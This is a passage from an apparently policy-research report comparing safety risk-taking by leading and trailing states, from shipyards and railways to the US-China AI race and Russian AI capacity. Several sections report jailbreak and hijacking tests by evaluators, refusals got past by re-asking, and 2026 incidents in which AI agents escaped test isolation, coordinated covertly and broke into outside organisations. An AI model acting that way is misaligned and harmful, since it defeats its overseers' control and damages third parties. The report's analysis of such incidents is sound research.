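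North Korea is much further behind in surface warships. The United States and South Korea have operated large modern destroyers for decades. North Korea began building its first two, of about 5,000 tonnes each, in May 2024. It launched the first, the Choe Hyon, on 27 April 2025. On 21 May, workers tried to launch the second at Chongjin while Kim Jong Un watched. The stern slid into the water too early, the bow stayed on land, and the ship rolled onto its side.

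Kim called the accident a "criminal act" and blamed "absolute carelessness, irresponsibility and unscientific empiricism". The authorities detained several officials, including the shipyard's chief engineer. Kim ordered workers to restore the ship before a ruling party meeting in June. They refloated it, and Kim attended a launch ceremony on 12 June, 22 days after the accident. Outside observers doubted the claim that the repairs were complete. The ship did not enter service until September 2026.

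A second destroyer couldn't have brought North Korea close to naval equality with its enemies, and launching it a few weeks later would have made almost no military difference. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter an invasion whatever the state of its navy. With v − w near zero, North Korea had no reason under the rule to take a shortcut, as predicted for a state far behind. If the shipyard did cut corners, the cause was probably something else.

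The most likely cause is pressure from superiors. An engineer who expects punishment for a delay has a reason to launch on time despite the risk, even if the delay wouldn't harm the country. The engineer's private stakes then differ from the state's, as a political leader's can. But no independent inquiry has found that the shipyard skipped a test, and its workers may instead have lacked experience with a ship of this size.

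North Korea had the same ruler and the same position in the world in April as in May, yet only the May launch, at Chongjin, failed. These national conditions may have made an accident more likely, but the immediate cause must lie in what happened at Chongjin. The only known harm was to North Korea's own ship, and there were no confirmed casualties.

### Chinese railways and reactors in 2011

At the start of 2011, China was expanding both high-speed rail and nuclear power very quickly. It had spent more than 700 billion yuan (about $109 billion) on high-speed rail in 2010. It was also on course to reach its 2020 nuclear power target of 40 gigawatts by 2015, according to *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

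China's high-speed rail and nuclear programmes both relied on foreign technology. The two trains in the Wenzhou crash were derived from Bombardier and Kawasaki designs, and China was building reactors from American and French designs. In rail, though, China trailed only in technology. It already had more than 8,500 kilometres of high-speed line and would soon have more than the rest of the world combined.

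On 23 July 2011, near the eastern city of Wenzhou, a high-speed train ran into another that was moving slowly after a stop, killing 40 people and injuring at least 192. Railway signals are supposed to be *fail-safe*, so that broken equipment shows danger and trains stop. But after lightning burnt out fuses in a trackside signalling unit, the system showed the section of track holding the first train as empty at the control centre, and controllers had already let the second train proceed.

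The first train's driver needed more than seven minutes to override the automatic protection system that had stopped it. When the train entered the next section, where the detectors worked, the control centre could see it again. The second driver received a warning to go carefully less than half a minute before his train hit the first one at 99 kilometres an hour. That is an ordinary speed for a train, so the crash didn't result from running trains too fast.

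The official inquiry, which reported that December, blamed flawed signalling equipment and poor management, and held 54 officials responsible. It also faulted the railway ministry for allowing the equipment into service. That finding is the best evidence of a skipped precaution in any of the five cases, because a proper test of whether the equipment failed safely should have exposed the flaw.

Competition with other countries is less clearly to blame. The pace of construction probably left less time for checks, but that pace came largely from domestic plans for growth. China's hopes of exporting trains gave it another reason to show quick results. The government had dismissed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, that February over alleged kickbacks from rail contracts, and corruption can lead to bad equipment on a railway even when construction isn't rushed. The ministry also supervised the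 safety of the trains it ran.

Five days after an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered checks of those operating or under construction (Reuters, *Nuclear power approvals frozen after Japan crisis*, 2011). The suspension was to last until officials had revised the safety standards (Beijing Review, *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants*, 2011).

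The government could easily have ended the pause early. The Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry One Year After Fukushima* reports that inspectors found no major violations and all the reactors met existing national rules. But when the State Council considered the inspection report and a new safety plan in February 2012, it approved neither and asked for changes.

China resumed approving nuclear plants in October 2012, after a pause of about 19 months, on stricter terms. Before Fukushima, some officials had expected as many as 40 new projects between 2011 and 2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied for plants. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012) reported that only a small number would now begin by 2015, all on the coast. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* adds that the government would allow only Generation III designs,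 which are newer and better protected against a meltdown.

China therefore slowed down in a technology where it trailed, even though it had not had an accident itself. The rule for shortcuts helps explain why. No rival would gain a lasting advantage if China built its reactors two years later, and coal plants could supply the electricity in the meantime, so e was low. A meltdown could force a large evacuation and damage the ruling party's authority, so a disaster looked very bad by comparison. China also learned more about the danger from Japan's accident without losing Chinese lives, which is one of the advantages of following.

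But the contrast with rail is smaller than it first appears:

| | High-speed rail | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the accident | Very fast | Very fast |
| Accident | Wenzhou, China, 23 July 2011 | Fukushima, Japan, 11 March 2011 |
| China suspends new approvals | After 18 days | After 5 days |
| Later changes | Lower speeds, a national safety review, better signalling | Fewer projects, coastal sites, newer designs |

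In both programmes, China built quickly until a disaster and then slowed down. The main difference is that the nuclear disaster happened in another country. A reactor meltdown in China in February 2011 might have made the nuclear programme the standard example of Chinese recklessness. Chinese rail engineers might also have checked their own equipment if a similar signal failure had caused a crash in Japan first.

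The comparison between China's rail and nuclear industries holds the country, regime and year constant, so it is strong evidence against the simple claim that trailing autocracies always press ahead. It can't isolate the effect of trailing, because China trailed technologically in both industries. The industries also had different regulators, and a reactor accident could do far more damage than a train crash.

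### How the choice of cases can mislead

Sputnik V, Nyonoksa and Chongjin can't show how often trailing states are careful, because these cases became well known when something went wrong or looked likely to. A trailing state that finished its tests and launched its ship a month late would rarely make the news, so the well-known cases may make trailing states look more reckless than they are.

Trailing states also usually outnumber leaders. Suppose one state leads in a technology and nine others trail, and each has the same 10% chance of a serious accident over a decade. On average, nine out of ten accidents would happen in trailing states, even though position had no effect. To compare the two groups, a researcher needs to know how many programmes each has, as well as how many accidents.

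Secrecy can have the opposite effect, because it hides accidents. North Korea rarely reports its accidents, and it may have admitted this one because many people saw it and satellites could photograph the ship. After Wenzhou, the Chinese authorities tried to restrict press coverage, and workers buried some of the wrecked carriages near the track. A list of known accidents may therefore miss many that happened in closed states, some of which trail in technology.

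Leading states have taken shortcuts as well. The United States was well ahead in reusable spacecraft when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. The investigation board found that pressure to keep the International Space Station on schedule had influenced the shuttle programme's decisions. Japan had decades more experience of nuclear power than China, yet a Japanese parliamentary inquiry called Fukushima a man-made disaster, blaming weak regulation and ignored warnings. Vlassov acknowledges that Covid-19 vaccine developers in every country hurried and that regulators simplified the usual testing.

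For each of the five cases, at least one other explanation fits the facts about as well as position does:

| Case | State's position | What hurrying could gain | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | Weeks behind | Being first to register a vaccine | A permissive regulator |
| Burevestnik | Level in nuclear weapons, behind in missile defence | Insurance against future defences | Prestige, the interests of weapons laboratories |
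| Destroyer | Decades behind | Almost nothing militarily | Fear of the ruler, inexperience |
| High-speed rail | Behind in technology, ahead in size | Growth, prestige, exports | Corruption, a ministry that supervised itself |
| Nuclear power | Behind | Earlier electricity | Fear of a meltdown, a separate regulator |

Sputnik V best fits the theory of the capable laggard, because Russia was close enough behind that a shortcut could change the result. But the race it could win was for publicity, and the vaccine's risks fell mostly on the people who took it. No state in these cases accepted a substantial risk of a shared disaster to overtake a rival, the behaviour that worries people most about AI.

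### What a proper test would need

No one seems to have published a systematic comparison of the safety records of technologically leading and trailing states. Historians and engineers have studied many accidents closely, but usually one at a time or within one industry, without recording whether the state responsible was ahead or behind.

For such a study, researchers would have to choose the programmes before looking at how they ended. They would then record whether each government completed a particular safety step, such as a phase 3 trial or a test of emergency equipment, regardless of whether an accident followed. Accidents alone are a poor measure of how much risk a government accepted because they depend partly on luck. The researchers would also need to know the state's position in the race when it made the decision. China's position in high-speed rail, for example, was very different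 in 2004, when it was buying foreign trains, than in 2011.

Testing whether trailing states accept greater safety risk would require many more than five cases. If leaders skipped a certain precaution in 10% of their programmes and trailing states skipped it in 20%, a researcher would need about 200 programmes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few technologies have that many programmes, and those in the same country aren't independent because they often share officials and regulators.

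Researchers could partly address the last problem by following a single state as its position changes, as suggested in the first section. For example, they could check whether a regulator demanded less evidence when its country fell behind and more once the country caught up.

Covid-19 vaccines might be the best place to start. Governments approved dozens of them within about two years, and the dates of most trials and approvals are public. For each vaccine, a researcher could record how many people had received a full course when the government first approved it, and whether phase 3 results were available. The researcher could then compare this evidence with how far each country's developers were behind the leading ones, and with how much evidence the same regulator had required for medicines before the pandemic. This would show whether Russia's decision was part of a wider pattern. The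 urgency of the pandemic would still complicate the comparison, because a country with many deaths had a good reason to approve a vaccine early even if nobody was racing.

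## China, close behind the United States in AI

Of the states that trail in AI, China most resembles the capable laggard in the formal models. Its developers are months behind the American ones and have the skills and money to build systems that matter. Whether China takes more risk than the United States depends on the terms in the rule for shortcuts, (v − w)e > d(1 − e), and finding out requires comparing Chinese developers with American ones.

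### How many months behind

Researchers measure the gap by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between the two releases. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce.

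Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers cyber skills, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *Open-weight models* lists its later findings.

| Source | What it measured | Date (2026) | Gap |
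|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | January to May | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | July | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | October | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters are private, but the strongest open-weight models have recently been Chinese. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities for most of 2025, so by its measurements the gap has since narrowed.

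Some measures make the gap look much smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model trailed Anthropic's best by only 3% in October, scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench tests against 83.4. But two models can have similar scores despite a large difference in ability if the questions are easy for both. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on advanced high school mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other computer languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

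Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In its own announcement, Zhipu ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

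The ranking also changes quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests that the gap could reach nine months. The nine-month figure is a guess, and the article supports it partly by treating Epoch's cyber result as a measure of general ability. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for most of 2026, and the gap was probably growing by the end of the year.

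### Chips and copying

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-eleventh of what it labels a speculative estimate for GPT-5. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so some Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for much of that trade. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that its major releases could come 12 months or more apart, instead of six, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027. These reports of delays rely on anonymous sources,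 and the rule allows for exceptions. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that officials will consider applications case by case, and that some data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

American companies have also tried to stop *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while the computing rule would do more to delay new flagship models.

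Chinese chips may fill part of the gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

These restrictions could make a shortcut either more or less attractive. The capable laggard in the first section declined the shortcut when copying gave it a 20% chance of winning safely, because the shortcut would raise its chance of winning only to 25%. If the leader blocked copying and nothing else changed, the laggard's chance of winning safely would fall back to 5% and it would take the shortcut. But if the restrictions also cut the shortcut's chance of success to 10%, the left side of the rule would be 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030, below the 0.044 on the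 right, and the laggard would decline again. Restrictions are most likely to backfire when they block copying without hampering the shortcut. A ban on distillation alone comes closer to this than a shortage of chips, which hampers both.

### What Beijing thinks it would lose

Enmity, the e in the rule, depends on what Chinese political leaders think would happen if the United States stayed ahead. The Chinese government clearly cares about its position. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping has repeatedly told officials to make the country self-reliant in chips and software.

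China's more recent targets are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI in science, industry, health care and public administration, and aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. If the benefits of AI come mainly from spreading it through the economy, a country that gets each new capability six months late still gets most of those benefits, so e is low. But e would be close to 1 if the first state to build a superintelligence could dominate the others, because a six-month lead might then determine which state dominates.

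*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Public documents support this, though they are weak evidence about secret programmes. Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as Stan (2026) explains in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, so the name of the new American-Chinese talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", isn't evidence that China is racing to superintelligence.

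Some Chinese companies state goals closer to those of their American rivals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. A company can therefore be racing toward a goal its government hasn't adopted. Its enmity may also be higher than the state's, because a developer that falls behind can go out of business.

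With the numbers from the first section, the capable laggard takes the shortcut once e passes about 0.35. Nobody can say with confidence whether Beijing is above or below such a threshold, and American policy may affect where it falls. If Chinese officials hear that the winner will take everything, and see the United States cutting off their supply of chips, they have more reason to believe that losing would be disastrous.

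### What the Chinese state requires

China has more binding rules for releasing AI services than the US federal government does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard lists 31 risks to check, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company must also show that its model declines at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse.

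Chinese officials are thus willing to slow developers down, even in a technology where the country trails. But most of these tests check what a model writes. This fits the earlier prediction that a regime will be strict about failures that threaten its power and may be less strict about others. The 2023 measures also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover a dangerous system during development.

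In their advice, official bodies have shown more concern about loss of control. A national standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024, that future systems might escape human control. A second version a year later gave more attention to such risks, to the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to the dangers of open-weight models. The framework isn't binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but sets no capability level at which a developer must stop.

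China has also agreed to discuss these risks with the United States. Negotiators from the two countries held talks on AI alongside trade negotiations in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, called the AI talks candid and constructive. Days later, the White House announced that the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

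The agreement included a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described setting up the channel as an aim of the coming talks in Shenzhen, along with sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The talks suggest that a disaster would matter to both governments, but the talks don't require either side to slow down or let the other inspect its laboratories.

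### What Chinese developers promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and be more open about their work. Zhipu had already signed an international pledge in Seoul that May, which required each company to publish a framework setting out which risks would be intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. Zhipu did not publish its framework by the deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025.

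The most detailed Chinese safety framework came from a state-backed research institute, not a leading company. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published "yellow lines" and "red lines" for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a red line should not be deployed. The framework shows that Chinese researchers can write such a policy, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

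Some Chinese companies publish safety tests. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, included results on harmful requests. DeepSeek judged R1's safety to be moderate on its own, similar to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and better with the company's separate filter on. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 compared how well several open-weight models resisted harmful prompts. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that other developers can use to filter unsafe questions and answers.

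These publications mostly cover whether a model will answer a harmful request. They say much less about what it could do if it did answer, or if it acted on its own. CAISI found that Zhipu had published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, safeguards against misuse, or resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). By contrast, Anthropic published a long account of its safety tests when it released Opus 4.6, whose cyber skills GLM-5.2 matched four months later.

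### What outside tests find

Government evaluators have filled part of this gap. CAISI combines many tests into one score by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. But when CAISI asked it to build attacks on known software flaws step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks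 that CAISI tried took control of the model.

Zhipu's model resisted misuse much better than DeepSeek's had a year earlier. NIST, which houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models (NIST, 2025). The two evaluations used different tests, so the numbers don't measure a trend, but they show that Chinese developers' models differ in how well they resist misuse, even when all of the developers trail the same leaders.

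*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on attacking a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real, well-protected company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

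The evaluators have interests of their own. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, also runs the controls on chip exports, and CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered Communist Party narratives as well as security. CAISI also tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It tested American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filter that Zhipu may add to its online service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the online service might give different results.

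Still, not all of CAISI's findings are hostile. It found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and it reproduced two of Zhipu's published benchmark results. AISI, which has no role in American export controls, likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

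### Publishing the weights

Testing a model without the company's filters is also realistic, because anyone can run it that way once the weights are public. The developer then can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and a skilled user can remove its tendency to refuse. This is the clearest way a trailing Chinese company adds danger of its own. A few months after an American company releases a dangerous capability behind monitoring and filters, a Chinese company may release a similar one without them.

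In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update containing them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. A gap of four to seven months gives them less time than they had in 2025.

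A company that trails its rivals has a commercial reason to publish its model's weights. Customers who wouldn't pay for the second-best model may use it if they can download it, change it and run it cheaply. A developer with the best model has more to lose by giving it away. Some companies have become less open as their models improved. Meta published its Llama models but offered its flagship Muse Spark only through its own interface in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba kept its largest Qwen 4 model closed. Companies can also publish because they believe in open research or, in China, because officials encourage it, so these examples suggest but don't prove a link between a company's position in the race and its openness.

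Whether publishing a model is a shortcut depends on what the model can do. Publishing a harmless model gives up only precautions that nobody needed. Publication also has benefits, including for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

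### The American record

That break-in, in July 2026, is the best-known AI accident so far, and the system belonged to the leader. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a supposedly isolated cyber test. The agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July.

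Both companies slowed down afterwards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused much more of its work in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the release of its next model. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

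No comparable break-in by a Chinese developer's agents is publicly known. This may be because Chinese developers are more careful, have less capable agents, or don't report such events. The American incidents became public largely because the companies and their victim disclosed them. The United States would therefore look more dangerous than China in a count of known accidents, but less dangerous in a comparison of published safety tests.

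American companies have weakened some promises too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a close rival keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. But the rival may be another American company, so the change alone doesn't show the effect of competition with China.

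### Why Chinese developers publish less about safety

The Chinese record is thinner, plausibly because the developers are behind, have fewer resources, or follow different rules about disclosure.

Limited resources explain some of it. DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Zhipu's revenue that year was only $105 million. A small company may not have the specialists to design new tests for biological or cyber risks. But running an existing test is cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Other cyber tests that CAISI used are public. Zhipu, which investors valued at about $65 billion in July 2026, could have afforded to run them and publish the results.

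Disclosure rules probably matter more. Chinese companies submit safety assessments to regulators, who don't usually publish them, so companies may have run tests that the public hasn't seen. American companies published safety reports voluntarily for several years, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 now requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. Investors and customers may expect such a document in San Francisco but not in Beijing.

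Being behind may reduce a developer's incentive to test its model, because the developer can tell itself that a more capable model is already available and its own adds little danger. This excuse is weak for an open-weight model, because outsiders can remove its safeguards, which they usually can't do with the more capable model.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ or C. The American companies xAI and Meta received a D or D−, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Since xAI and Meta have plenty of money, neither nationality nor lack of money explains the whole pattern.

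The grades fit the idea that trailing companies do less for safety, since the three leaders in capability also got the highest grades. But eight companies are too few to show whether a company's position in the race or its management explains its grade. Anthropic's founders, for example, made safety a main purpose of the company before it had any lead. Companies also earn credit in the index for publishing information, which favours those in countries where disclosure is normal.

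The evidence therefore suggests that the documents are missing mainly because disclosure norms differ, and to a lesser extent because staff are limited. Position in the race more directly influences whether developers publish their weights. To learn whether it also affects testing, researchers would need to see what Chinese developers test in private and whether they test more as they catch up.

### Does an American lead buy safety?

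Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a large lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, and thought the United States would then need to be able to slow down and solve safety problems. It could spend part of a one- or two-year lead on that work, but if it led by only a month or two, any delay might let China pass.

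Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument in September 2026. In a passage Qian quotes, he wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants measures, including chip controls, to keep the lead as large as possible.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety, s = Δ/e, supports the basic idea, since a wider gap (Δ) allows more safety. But the policy could fail by also raising enmity (e). Suppose controls widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.4, and the hostility they cause raises enmity from 0.6 to 0.8. The leader's safety is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, the same as before. And in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that still has a working shortcut may become more dangerous when it has less chance of catching up safely.

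A country's lead can also be much larger than its top company's lead. If OpenAI is a few weeks ahead of Anthropic or Google, it may feel unable to slow down even when every Chinese company is six months behind. An American lead improves safety only if the American companies coordinate or their government makes them all slow down.

Qian, a researcher at GovAI, objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. She asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead, and none had a clear answer. Benchmarks have shown China months behind for the past year, yet many Americans describe it as catching up or about to win. They point to its supply of engineers, electricity or data. Qian argues that these advantages wouldn't let China overtake the United States during a slowdown, mainly because it lacks advanced chips. If the lead people want keeps growing, they can always argue for getting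 further ahead before slowing down.

The pauses of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work while they were months ahead of China, which fits Aschenbrenner's view that a leader has time to do so. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, a small part of the lead, and they followed accidents. American companies hadn't used the lead beforehand to make sure their agents couldn't break out.

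Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the United States could regulate AI without losing to China. They reported that Chinese researchers estimated their own language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. They also argued that Chinese developers relied on American advances and would slow down if American developers did. The gap has since shrunk to months, so regulation that delayed American models by a year would carry more risk of losing the lead now than in 2023.

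The drafting argument has held up better. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without drafting supports it, and so do the delays that followed the American crackdown on distillation. If China's speed depends partly on American progress, a slowdown in the United States would reduce the American lead by less than Amodei's statement implies. If American developers had a six-month lead and stopped for three months while Chinese developers kept their full speed, the lead would fall to three months. If half of Chinese progress came from following American developers, the lead would fall only to about four and a half months.

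But Chinese companies can follow the United States without being careful. They have copied capabilities within months, while their published safety work has lagged further behind. The best evidence that China is careful comes from the state, which requires companies to register and test public AI services, though these requirements mostly concern content.

A third view is that fear of falling behind pushes both countries. The China scholar Samm Sacks told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". An American official can read that as a reason to hurry, and a Chinese official as a sign that one more effort would close the gap. The United States responds to an expected Chinese gain much as it did to the supposed Soviet missile lead in the 1950s. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, expecting the laggard to keep racing can be enough to stop a leader from holding back.

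The new limits on overseas computing power will test the argument that a lead gives developers time for precautions. If the limits delay Zhipu's and Moonshot's next flagship models into 2027, American developers will have several extra months. The American developers' release dates and the length of their safety testing will show whether they use any of that time for precautions. How Chinese developers test and release their delayed models will show whether falling further behind makes them hurry.

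## States far behind in AI: Russia, Iran, North Korea and the middle powers

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no realistic prospect of matching American AI models within months, as China might. The rule for shortcuts predicts that such states won't skip precautions to build the most advanced AI, because doing so would hardly bring them closer to being first. But a drone or a hacking tool can be useful without the most advanced AI, and a state that is far behind may have a good reason to field one before testing it properly.

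### The distance

Russia has a stronger AI industry than Iran or North Korea, led by the internet company Yandex and the state-owned bank Sber. In September 2026, Yandex released Alice AI Foundation, a model it says it trained from scratch. According to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026), the model has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and Yandex trained it on 18 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so this model needed roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about 18 times as large, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 200 times as large. OpenAI used about as many operations to train GPT-3 in 2020 as Yandex used for its model, though better methods make the Yandex model far more capable.

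Sber, which builds larger models, released GigaChat 4 in November 2026 and claimed that it ranks among the best open-weight models in the world. Its main new feature is the ability to carry out long, multistep tasks, but Sber conceded in its announcement, published in Business News This Week as *Sber unveils GigaChat 4, model capable of operating autonomously*, that leading foreign models could already do this. Sber also offers to build national models for friendly governments. Its deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, admitted that these would at first be less intelligent in some areas than models from Anthropic or DeepSeek, according to Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава, но имал отлични "традиционни ценности*.

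Many Russian AI systems are built on foreign models. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study, finds that Russian developers mostly adapt open-weight models such as the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from a Qwen model's weights, which made some experiments up to 20 times faster, according to iPhones.ru's *Герман Греф заявил, что Яндекс дообучает (китайский) Qwen, и это не радует*. In July 2026, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, claimed that Yandex merely retrained Chinese models. Yandex denied it, and the new model it released two months later looks partly like a reply.

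A shortage of computing power will make this gap hard to close. Russia's AI strategy aims to raise national capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, where an exaflop is a quintillion operations per second. The lower figure is close to the combined score of Russia's machines in the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which measures high-precision arithmetic. Chips typically do the simpler arithmetic of AI training many times faster. If they do it 16 times faster and run at 40% of their peak speed, those machines together would need about 140 days to train Kimi K2.5 and more than four years to train GPT-5. At 1 exaflop, Russia could train GPT-5 in about four months, but by 2030 American developers will have had years to advance further.

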